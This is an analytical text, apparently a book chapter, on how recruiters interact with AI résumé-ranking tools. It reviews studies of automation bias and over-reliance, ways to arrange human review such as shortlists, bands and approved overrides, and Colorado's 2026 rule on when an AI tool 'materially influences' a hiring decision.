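A common argument for keeping a person in the process is that the person will notice and correct a biased tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who completed 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios for 16 occupations. Eight of the occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control how strongly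 it favoured one race.

Each scenario had five male candidates. Two were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used the four that a separate group of people had rated most alike in quality. Names and memberships in student or heritage associations indicated race. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

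Everyone did the first scenario without AI. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on the output of three real language models run on the same kind of résumés, and also tested an equal bias in the opposite direction. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

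The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates, and the estimated probability that participants chose more White candidates than others.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
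| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favours White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favours the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants followed the bias up to about 90% of the time, whichever group it favoured. Under moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted noticeably only when the bias was severe, and then in only about 10% to 15% of cases. Some of the smaller differences, such as the one between neutral and moderately biased recommendations for low-status jobs, could be due to chance.

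Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably indicate how much it affected them. Among those who rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the probability of choosing mostly White candidates by about 45 percentage points. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against those stereotypes. This part of the analysis, which Wilson and colleagues describe as exploratory, suggests that people may be better at dismissing a bias they recognise than one they don't expect.

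The study also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces share a key with high-status words. Many employers use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first appeared to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%. Participants who did so chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs and fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

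This is weak support for the remedy. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no follow-up comparison between individual conditions was significant. The effect was also not specific to biased recommendations, so it doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting the software. The test may simply have made them think about race or guess what the study was about. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

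The participants were American users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and received $8.65 for about 25 minutes. They most often reported having a little experience of hiring and managing staff, and Surati and colleagues note that the study included no human resources professionals. About 15% of the original scenarios were excluded because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some people were reading quickly. Experience with hiring did not seem to affect the results, but the researchers measured it with a single question, which had three possible answers and also covered managing staff.

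The online task also lacked much of a recruiter's situation, since nobody got a job, no colleague asked for an explanation, and participants could not talk to candidates or look for more information. An even bigger limitation is that the résumés were equally good, so participants who saw no difference between the four candidates had little reason not to follow the AI and lost nothing by doing so. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a biased AI when candidates are about equally good, but not that they would do so even when another candidate was clearly better. Near-ties are common in real rankings, though, especially around the cut-off for a shortlist, where a small bias can decide who gets an interview.

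### Recruiters with a list they could ignore

Kaya and Bogers found a different pattern among professional recruiters at Jobindex, who partly corrected the gender imbalance in the software's suggestions. For each of the 58,765 vacancies in the study, the software listed 100 candidates. Recruiters could check the list before searching the CV database, or skip it and only search. They checked the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695.

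This is a quasi-experiment because recruiters chose for each job whether to look at the list, instead of being randomly assigned to use it or not. They often based the choice on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. Any difference between the jobs where they looked at the list and those where they didn't may therefore come from the jobs themselves.

Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in its search results, so the recruiters could not pick women by name or photograph there. It stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender in September 2021. The researchers inferred missing genders from first names, and found the same trends when they included only people who had stated their gender.

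They divided the selection rate for available women by the rate for men, as in the adverse impact example, so 1 means equal rates. To judge the recommender alone, they took as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted for that vacancy.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the recommender's list, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
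| Contacted when the recruiter checked the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest result, and that the combination was more than the sum of its parts. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence for this. (The text of the paper gives the gap as 0.063, but its table gives 0.041.) The top of the recommender's list was slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters checked it, at 0.71, than for all vacancies together, which implies roughly 0.68 for the vacancies where they didn't. This difference of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter chose anyone, and it could account for most of the 0.04 difference in the final result.

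The evidence that recruiters corrected the list is stronger, because it doesn't require comparing different jobs. On the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio rose from 0.71 at the top of it to 0.79 among the listed candidates they contacted. The balance also improved as recruiters paid closer attention, from 0.73 among all the candidates they viewed to 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. But candidates from the list were still less balanced than those the same recruiters found by searching, so human assessment removed only part of the imbalance.

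It is unclear why recruiters made the lists more balanced. The researchers suggest that recruiters may have wanted diversity, consciously or not, but it is hard to select for diversity when gender is hidden. Recruiters may instead have valued experience that the recommender underrated and that was more common in women's CVs. The recommender may also have learned a bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photographs.

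The ratios compare selected candidates with everyone available in the database, rather than only those qualified for each job. If many vacancies were in trades where few women work, the ratio could be below 1 even if no choice was unfair. Comparing candidates within job categories removes some of this problem, and men still had the higher rate in about 85% of the 87 categories. Gender balance also does not show whether the recruiters chose better workers.

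Workload may partly explain why recruiters only sometimes correct a tool. The gender balance varied considerably from month to month, and recruiters had instructions to spend less time on each job in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers consider this a plausible cause of the variation but didn't test it. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation, so working conditions may matter more than finding unusually fair-minded recruiters.

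### Whether better software makes recruiters less careful

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to interview the applicant. He told them to consider only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured participants' mathematical ability, so every application had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

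He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three tools, which were right about 75%, 85% and over 99% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the tool, receiving feedback after each, and then judged 32 without feedback. The main results cover those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

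| Tool | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Right over 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 |

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with the 85% tool followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool. This fits the paper's title, but recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool. The clearest difference from working without a tool was that recruiters with the 75% tool took longer, perhaps because they were checking it or did not know what to make of it. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application did not differ significantly.

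The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The difference between 75% and 74% correct could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure that gave recruiters more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better on that measure (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from the HBS AI Institute at the business school where he works, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time spent but not for accuracy.

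Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. The better tool alone would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters' changes reduced this to 74%. The recruiters with the weaker tool barely improved on its accuracy. Collins would therefore take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. This seems right for Dell'Acqua's task, where the recruiters had little information that the software lacked, but it doesn't follow for a hiring manager who has interviewed the finalists.

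Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to these words and not to the accuracy. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously. Collins expects the results on time and effort to hold up in a replication but doubts that the accuracy result would. No direct replication seems to have appeared, and the business school's summary still cites the study as a 2022 working paper.

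### Too much agreement and too many overrides

Over-reliance may seem hard to square with the finding of Hoffman and colleagues that recruiters who overrode a test more often made worse hires. But the same people can make both mistakes, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters apparently did. If the 85% tool was right on exactly 85% of the 32 applications, its accuracy, the recruiters' accuracy and the rate at which they followed it imply roughly this split for every 100 applications:

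| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter followed it | 67 | 7 |
| Recruiter went against it | 18 | 8 |

They corrected about 8 of the tool's mistakes, roughly half, but also overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. This split is only approximate, since the same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe. Even the recruiters whose tool was almost never wrong went against it 15% of the time. An employer who told everyone to override less would have prevented many of the 18 mistakes but lost some of the 8 corrections. Telling everyone to be more critical might have led to more corrections, but at the risk of more correct recommendations being overturned.

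The time people have partly determines which mistake they are more likely to make. The payroll recruiter accepts the ranking for all 170 files she never opens, where she has the least evidence of her own. She reads the top 30 closely, and there she finds enough detail to construct reasons for reordering them. Her overall override rate would hide both habits.

Trust affects the balance too. Dell'Acqua's recruiters sensibly followed more accurate tools more often, but to the wrong degree. Seeing a tool make mistakes can reduce people's trust in it too much. To prevent this, *Barriers to AI Adoption* told workers in advance that the AI was right 85% of the time, so that a single error would be less likely to put them off.

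Higher stakes could make people rely on a recommendation more or less. A recruiter who expects blame for overruling the software has a reason to follow it, as the theoretical model predicts. The recruiters whom Hoffman and colleagues studied generally did not supervise the people they hired, so a bad override probably had little effect on them. A manager who will work with the new administrator every day has more reason to read the files carefully. None of these studies varied the stakes, so they cannot show which effect is stronger in hiring.

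Having a favoured candidate probably makes the largest difference to how people treat a ranking, though this is also untested here. Wilson and colleagues gave participants, who had little chance to form a favourite, four minutes to assess equally qualified strangers. A manager who has met the finalists, or knows one of them, often has a favourite before he looks at the ranking. He can cite the ranking as objective support if it puts his favourite first, or say that software misses what matters if it puts her fifth, and choose her either way.

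### Reasons for agreeing

People need to give a reason for accepting a ranking as much as for overriding it. An employer that asks for reasons only when people override the ranking makes it harder for them to disagree, and leaves the tool's mistakes unexamined whenever they accept them.

A recruiter's reason for agreeing with a ranking can be short. If she knows only the scores, she can honestly say that she is relying on them, but she should then be able to say what evidence there is that the score predicts performance in this job. If she says she reviewed the file and agreed, she should be able to name something in it that supports the decision. For the 14th-ranked applicant, writing "I agree with the assessment" would only repeat the software's mistake. Checking a reason such as "the job requires a degree and the CV lists only a vocational course" would reveal that the software had misread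 the Diplom.

A recruiter can't write a separate reason for each of 190 rejections. If she rejects everyone below a cut-off, she can give one reason for the whole group, provided the company has evidence that people below the cut-off tend to do worse. She can then spend her time on the applicants just above and below it, where the score is least useful for telling who is better and a biased recommendation can most easily decide the outcome.

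## Arranging who sees the ranking, when, and what they may change

Besides asking people for reasons, an employer can decide when they see a ranking and how much of it they may change. The payroll company, with 200 applicants for one job, could arrange this in at least five ways. These differ in how independent the person's judgement stays from the score, and in what happens when the two disagree.

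### The software makes the shortlist

In the simplest arrangement, ranking software scores the 200 files and passes the top ten to the hiring manager, who interviews those candidates and picks one. The company's main decision is how long the shortlist should be.

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies this problem mathematically. In its model, software ranks a set of options and shows the top few to a person, who picks the one she likes best. The aim is to choose the best option, but both the software and the person make random errors. The software makes the choice if it shows only one option, and the person chooses alone if it shows them all.

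Suppose the software and the manager would each pick the best of three finalists 67% of the time. Under the model's main assumption about errors, the chance of choosing the best one rises to 69% if the software drops its lowest-ranked finalist and the manager chooses between the other two. The manager sometimes corrects the software's first choice, and the software sometimes removes a weak finalist whom the manager would have chosen. Donahue and colleagues prove that a list of two always helps when the software and the manager are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

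The gain depends on that independence. If the manager takes the software's order as the truth and makes his own random errors around it, the probability of choosing the best finalist falls to 55%. Donahue and colleagues prove that such complete anchoring makes the pair worse than the software alone for a list of any length. In their simulations with partial anchoring, the pair could still do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. The company should therefore give the manager the ten names in alphabetical order, without scores.

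The result also depends on whether the software or the manager is more accurate. If the software alone picks the best finalist 74% of the time and the manager alone 67%, letting the manager choose between the software's top two gives 71%, which is worse than the software alone. If their accuracies are swapped, the pair does about as well as the manager alone. Once the software nearly always puts the best option on the list, improving it further adds little, while better judgement in the final choice always helps. The proofs for unequal accuracy cover only three options, but simulations with ten showed the same asymmetry.

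An employer with 200 applicants cares more about how well the new employee performs than about finding the single best person. The next table gives the expected performance of the person hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. It assumes that the ranker has a validity of 0.4, that its errors are independent of the interviewer's, and that the manager hires whoever interviews best.

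| Applicants interviewed | Interview validity 0.4 | Interview validity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

With the better interview, a shortlist of about ten is best. Interviewing twenty more candidates would take the company perhaps 20 hours and gain it nothing, because each extra candidate is also another chance for a weak applicant to interview well. With the weaker interview, the best shortlist has between two and five candidates, and a manager who interviews ten does slightly worse than one who hires the top-ranked applicant without interviewing anyone.

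In these figures, a longer list lowers expected performance only because the manager ignores the score after the first stage. If he combines the score and the interview mark with the right weights, then with the more valid interview, expected performance rises from about 1.4 with ten interviews to 1.44 with 200. Interviewing more than ten candidates therefore mostly just takes more time.

A short list leaves out many good applicants. At a validity of 0.4, the applicant who would do the job best has about a 28% chance of ranking in the top ten and about a 53% chance of ranking in the top 30. Interviewing one or two randomly chosen applicants from further down the ranking would give the company some idea of how often the short list leaves out good people.

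### The person judges first

In an independent-first review, the recruiter reads a file and records a rating or a provisional decision before the software shows her its score. She may then revise her judgement. The company can compare her two judgements to see how much the score influenced her.

She cannot do this for everyone, because 200 files at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours. The company could ask her to review the top 30 in random order, which would take two and a half hours. She would know that the software had rated all of them fairly highly, but not which it had ranked highest. Hiding the scores from the hiring manager until he has marked the interviews takes almost no effort and prevents the scores from anchoring his marks.

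Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested when to show people the ranking. They asked 122 people in Germany, mostly students, to imagine hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to six applicants introduce themselves for about a minute each before choosing one. About a third of the participants saw a ranking before they listened. Another third saw it after making a first choice, which they could then change, and the rest never saw one. The ranking put two applicants in each of three groups, for high, medium and low suitability.

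Changing when people saw the ranking made no significant difference to how well they chose or how long they took. By the last two rounds, almost everyone was choosing one of the two best applicants, with or without a ranking, so the task was too easy to reveal much. Over the first three rounds, people who saw a ranking at either point did slightly better than those who saw none, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

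People who saw the ranking afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions than those who saw it first. Their confidence in their ability to do the task also rose more, from 5.30 to 5.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.23 to 5.50 in the other group. This may be because the ranking agreed with their first choice in 84% of cases. Langer and colleagues suggest that participants treated the ranking as feedback. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt for the result.

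The experiment therefore supports judging first as a way to make the work more satisfying, but provides little evidence on whether judging first prevents over-reliance. The researchers had written the applicants' speeches to fit the three groups and checked them with other people, so the ranking contained no errors for participants to catch. Langer and colleagues expect that a less reliable ranking, shown after people have made their own judgments, could confuse them, take up more time and lead them to reconsider good decisions. A useful follow-up would give real recruiters a ranking with known mistakes and count how many they leave uncorrected under each order of viewing.

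The theory of Donahue and colleagues gives a better reason for the recruiter to judge first, since the gain it predicts requires independent errors. But letting her revise her rating after seeing the system's recommendation can undo that independence. Suppose she marks the 14th-ranked applicant "invite", then sees "Do not invite" on the screen and changes her answer. If she does this every time, her own judgement has no effect on the decisions. She may also learn to rush the first rating because she knows the recommendation will follow. One remedy is to let her change a rating only when she can name something in the file that she had missed. Another is to keep both judgements and combine them by a rule.

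### People rate and a formula combines

In this arrangement, people supply measurements and a formula compares the candidates. The payroll company might measure three things, such as accuracy with figures, knowledge of tax rules and skill in dealing with complaints. Interviewers use a guide to rate every finalist from 1 to 5 on each. The formula adds these ratings to the ranker's score, using weights the company fixed beforehand, to re-rank the ten finalists. The manager hires the top finalist unless he can justify an override.

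The arrangement uses what people notice without relying on them to weigh it consistently, but managers dislike having no say. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, measured how much accuracy is lost by giving them some. They recruited 269 people with hiring experience on an online work platform. Each predicted the performance of 40 applicants from a cognitive test, a conscientiousness test and a rating from an unstructured interview. The researchers varied how participants made their predictions. The last column of the table shows how well the payroll company's shortlist of ten would perform on average at each validity, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

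| Procedure | Validity | Gain for the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgement | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Formula's prediction, which the person may adjust | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Formula with weights the person chose | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Formula with prescribed weights | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Every departure from the prescribed formula lowered validity, but both compromises did much better than holistic judgement. People who kept some say felt 0.96 standard deviations more in control than those who had to use the prescribed formula. Their stated intention to use the procedure was only 0.28 standard deviations higher, with an interval that starts at zero.

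Participants saw only the three numbers that the formula used, so their adjustments could hardly have improved on it. The drop from 0.36 to 0.28 is therefore a fair estimate of the loss from adjustment when people have no extra information. A manager who has interviewed the finalists might lose less, or even do better than the formula.

*The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* reports two earlier studies with students by the same group, which Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021) also summarise in a conference poster. The 342 participants predicted university applicants' first-year grades from school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. They preferred choosing one set of weights for all applicants, or adjusting a model's predictions, to accepting the model's predictions unchanged. Both procedures generally predicted slightly better than holistic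 judgement, but the unadjusted model always did best. Telling participants how well each measure predicts helped a little when they chose weights, but not when they judged holistically or adjusted the model. The first study also let participants choose new weights for each applicant, but the researchers dropped this version because the results were unpromising.

Letting managers choose the weights once is a good way to give them a say, because moderate errors in the weights reduce validity only slightly. If the ranker and the interview each have a validity of 0.4 and their errors are independent, the combined validity is 0.53 with equal weights and 0.50 if the manager gives one of them 70% of the weight. It falls to 0.43 at 90%, so the company might limit the weights managers can choose. It should also tell managers the known validities before they choose.

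Another way to give people a say is to let them change the result slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three studies that paid participants for accurate forecasts. In one task, described in Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, participants predicted a student's percentile ranking. They could use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. According to the paper's abstract, this held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes allowed.

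Participants did better because more of them used the algorithm, not necessarily because their changes improved it. Letting the payroll managers adjust the formula therefore offers no such gain if they already follow it, but allowing small changes may do more good than harm if they would otherwise ignore it.

Suppose the company lets the manager move any finalist's total by up to two points. By raising one finalist and lowering another, he can reverse any gap of less than four points. He can put a finalist with 77 above one with 80, but he can't put a finalist with 72 there. The limit lets him reverse only close calls, where a wrong change does little damage. It also stops him from acting on a lapsed certificate, so the company needs a separate way to handle facts like that.

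This arrangement tends to fail when interviewers skew their ratings. An interviewer who wants to hire Bea can give her 5 for everything, and the formula will add up those marks. Having two interviewers rate separately helps. The arrangement may also fail because people stop using it. In a review of the research on selection, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer found that people used evidence-based procedures more when they had autonomy over them, and less when they received feedback on outcomes. The second finding fits the experiments in which people gave up on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

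### Unordered bands

A company that doesn't want small differences in score to matter can group candidates with similar scores into one band and hide their order within it. The recruiter or manager then chooses from the top band using other information.

Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein described this use of bands in 1991 as a way to reduce the adverse impact that can come from hiring strictly in order of test scores. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg explain that banding is based on the premise that no measure is perfectly reliable, so a difference between two applicants' scores may be only measurement error.

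The usual width of a band follows from the test's reliability, the correlation between scores when the same people take equivalent versions of the test. A reliability of 1 means no measurement error. The typical error in one score is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so its typical error is √2 times larger. Multiplying by 1.96 covers 95% of the differences that would arise by chance between two equally good people:

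**band width = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)**

The payroll scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the top applicant has about 86. A band that starts at the top score would look like this:

| Reliability | Band width in points | Lowest score in the band | Applicants in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 75.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14.9 | 71.1 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 18.2 | 67.8 | 22 |
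| 0.5 | 23.5 | 62.5 | 43 |

Even at a reliability of 0.8, which is not especially low, the band is wider than the standard deviation. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* similarly finds that bands are likely to include a large share of applicants when reliability is moderate to low.

Reliability is harder to estimate for an AI ranker than for a test. Software that gives the same CV the same score every time looks perfectly reliable, which would shrink the band to nothing, even though the applicant might have received a different score by describing the same career in other words. The company would get a better estimate by scoring two CVs that the same person wrote independently. Human ratings add further error because interviewers may disagree. In *Creating Test Score Bands for Assessments Involving Ratings*, Scherbaum, Dickson and colleagues (2018) propose estimating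 reliability with a method that can account for several sources of error. Bowler, Gasperson and colleagues (2013) argue that even the standard formula for the error in a single score is incorrect.

Bands have been controversial since the start. In 1991 Frank Schmidt argued that the logic of all banding procedures is fatally flawed, because they ignore large differences inside a band and treat tiny differences at its edge as meaningful. The payroll company would have this problem at a reliability of 0.8. The first applicant would be in the same band as the 13th, although her expected performance is about 0.49 standard deviations higher. The 14th would be just outside the band, with an expected performance only about 0.02 standard deviations below the 13th's.

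*Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts the inconsistency but replies that many measurement and decision systems share it. Any pass mark has it, as does a shortlist of exactly ten. This is a fair defence against the charge that banding is illogical, but it does not show that banding is a good idea. The dispute was still going on ten years later, when Campion, Outtz and colleagues (2001) presented separate answers from proponents, critics and neutral observers in *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection*.

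The effect of a band on expected performance depends on how the manager chooses within it. If he picks one of the 13 at random, the person he hires has an expected performance of 0.77, compared with 1.10 for the top scorer. If he interviews all 13 with a validity of 0.4 and hires the best, the figure is about 1.35, the same as with a shortlist of about that length. A random choice ignores the differences in score within the band, which are some evidence about who is better even when they are smaller than the measurement error.

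Bands usually fail when people treat "no significant difference" as permission to choose anyone they like, so the company should specify in advance the criteria for choosing between people in the same band.

### Approved or limited overrides

In the last arrangement, the manager sees the ranking and the evidence about each candidate but can override the ranking only within set limits. The company either requires a second person to approve each override or gives each manager a fixed allowance, such as one override for every ten hires. There seems to be no direct test of either rule in hiring, so the case for them rests on arithmetic and on evidence about overrides in general.

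Any such rule discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. The manager with useful private information, described earlier, chose the fifth applicant over the first in 28% of pairs and gained 0.09 standard deviations of performance on average. If he finds the paperwork and the awkward conversation about as bad as losing 0.2 standard deviations of performance, he picks the fifth in only 17% of pairs. The average gain falls only to 0.08, because he gives up the overrides he had least reason to make.

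Another manager might be equally confident in his impressions even though they are unrelated to performance. The same hurdle reduces his overrides from 28% to 17% of pairs and his average loss from 0.08 to 0.05. A company with both managers would gain overall from the rule.

This only works if the hurdle deters both managers equally. A conscientious manager may doubt his reasons and not ask for an override, while an overconfident one fills in the form every time. A junior recruiter who has found a real mistake may not want to trouble a director. In such cases the company loses good overrides and keeps the bad ones. The hurdle also adds to the pressure that already makes some people follow a recommendation against their own judgement.

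If a second person must approve overrides and can tell good reasons from bad, she reduces the number of overrides and raises the share that are right. In the earlier example, a recruiter made about 12 overrides in 100 files, and 2 were right. An approver who accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones lets through about 4, of which almost half are right. To be that accurate, she has to check the evidence, such as the applicant's certificate. If she sees only the ranking and a sentence from the recruiter, she may refuse almost everything, or approve almost everything out of courtesy.

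An allowance is simpler to run, but the manager has to use it without knowing what cases will come later. Suppose he may override in 10% of those pairs. If he could see the whole year's choices at once and override in the strongest cases, he would keep about two-thirds of the benefit of free choice. If he overrides in the first cases that seem good enough, he keeps about a third. He may also come to treat the allowance as an entitlement, and use an override left over in December on an applicant he happens to like.

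Limits on how many changes a manager may make to the ranking, and requirements to have changes approved, should not apply to the correction of factual errors. If the software has misread five German degrees, a manager allowed only two changes would have to leave three applicants with the wrong score. A company that requires approval for departing from the ranking could also have the approver review some decisions that followed it, so that agreeing with the ranking is not always the easier option.

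### When people and software beat the better of the two

Employers often assume that a person and a tool together will outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption across many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together.

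On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to MIT Sloan, where Malone works. Combinations were most likely to succeed in creating content and in tasks where people working alone outperformed the AI. They often fell short in making decisions, which hiring involves.

The comparison is demanding, because a combination of person and tool can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than the other. In the experiment by Neumann and colleagues, people who adjusted a formula's predictions did much better than people who judged alone, but worse than the formula. An employer whose alternative is a recruiter with no tool may therefore gain from a combination that is a failure by the meta-analysis's standard. The meta-analysis also covers many kinds of task, and its search ended before employers could use today's language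 models, so its average does not predict how a particular recruiter will do with a particular ranker.

But its pattern fits the mathematics and the hiring experiments well. Donahue and colleagues found that a pair gains over a wider range of accuracies when the person is the more accurate partner. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had little information of their own, did worse than the 85% tool. Aka and colleagues found that AI interview reports helped recruiters, but they did not test the software choosing alone.

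Before choosing an arrangement, the payroll company should therefore ask what information the recruiter or manager will have that the ranker lacks. If the manager will learn most from the interviews, the company could use the software to choose the top ten, hide their scores until the interviewers have rated everyone, and then use a formula to combine each candidate's score and ratings. It could require approval for any departure from the result.

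No study has apparently compared all five arrangements, so the matches below are inferences from the evidence on each.

| Arrangement | Number of applications | Quality of the score | Information only people hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes the shortlist | Hundreds or more | Tested, and better than a quick reading of the files | Emerges later, in good interviews |
| Person judges first | Up to a few dozen, or the finalists | Modest or uncertain | Visible in the file or interview, but hard to specify in advance |
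| People rate and a formula combines | As many as people can rate, usually the finalists | Known well enough to give it a weight | Substantial, and ratable for every finalist |
| Unordered bands | Many, with close scores at the top | Useful, with a known measurement error | Enough to choose within a band by agreed criteria |
| Approved or limited overrides | Many, for similar jobs | Good, with a record to prove it | Rare but decisive facts |

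## When the law treats the final choice as a human one

An employer's choice among these arrangements can also determine which laws it has to follow. Several laws on automated decisions apply only if software makes or shapes the decision, and they impose duties such as warning applicants, explaining rejections or testing the tool for bias. An employer that wants to avoid these duties can say that a person decided. This is nearly always true in some sense, since someone at the payroll company clicks the button that rejects 190 people. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide how much a person must do for the decision to count as human.

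Some legal tests of whether a human made the final choice concern procedure, such as what the decision-maker read and whether she could change the result. Others concern effect, meaning how far the score determined the outcome. Effect is closer to what applicants care about, but it is hard to prove because even the decision-maker may not know how much the score influenced her.

### Colorado's definition of influence

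Colorado has the most detailed test. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the governor signed a new law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone an employer doing business there considers for an opportunity in the state.

The law covers technology that an employer uses to "materially influence" an important decision, including whom to select for a job. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this in two parts, and both must be true:

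1. The software's output is a factor in the decision, and more than a "de minimis" (negligible) one.
2. The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, recommending someone or limiting the options.

The definition excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, but it has no exception for decisions that a person reviews, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The firm adds that the output will matter in most cases, because otherwise the employer would have no reason to use the tool.

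The exclusions depend more on the type of tool than on how much it influences the decision. The law does not cover tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review, although a summary that omits an applicant's best experience can lead to her rejection just as a low score can. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. The payroll company could probably combine test and interview marks in such a spreadsheet without the law applying, even if it always hired the person with the highest total. If one of the columns held the AI ranker's score, the law would still apply to the ranker itself.

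### From the August draft to the adopted rule

The law lets the state's attorney general clarify "materially influence" through rules. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two versions and invited public comment on which was better. Both contained a presumption of influence, which the employer would have to disprove. The presumption applied if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it (or the employer used it to screen what she saw), and the decision matched it.

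The versions differed in how an employer could rebut the presumption. Under the first, the employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output was available to her, had never viewed the output, or had decided against it. It could also show that a documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade average, had determined the decision. Under the second, the employer would have to show that the decision-maker had examined other substantial information, that her decision fitted it, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

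The two versions also defined a negligible factor differently. The first treated only a trifling or incidental influence as negligible, so an output could count even if other factors mattered more. The second was more favorable to employers because an output could be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role. A score that contributed a tenth of the final decision would probably count under the first version but perhaps not under the second.

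The department chose the second version for its interim draft of 6 October and adopted the final text in November. Staney (2026) quotes the main passages in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's newsletter. The table compares these passages with the August versions.

| | August, first version | August, second version | Adopted rule, as Staney reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
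| When influence is presumed | Decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it | Same | Employer reviewed the output before or during the decision |
| Judgement recorded before seeing the output | Listed as evidence against influence | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| Independent review of other substantial information | Not listed by name | Listed | Listed |
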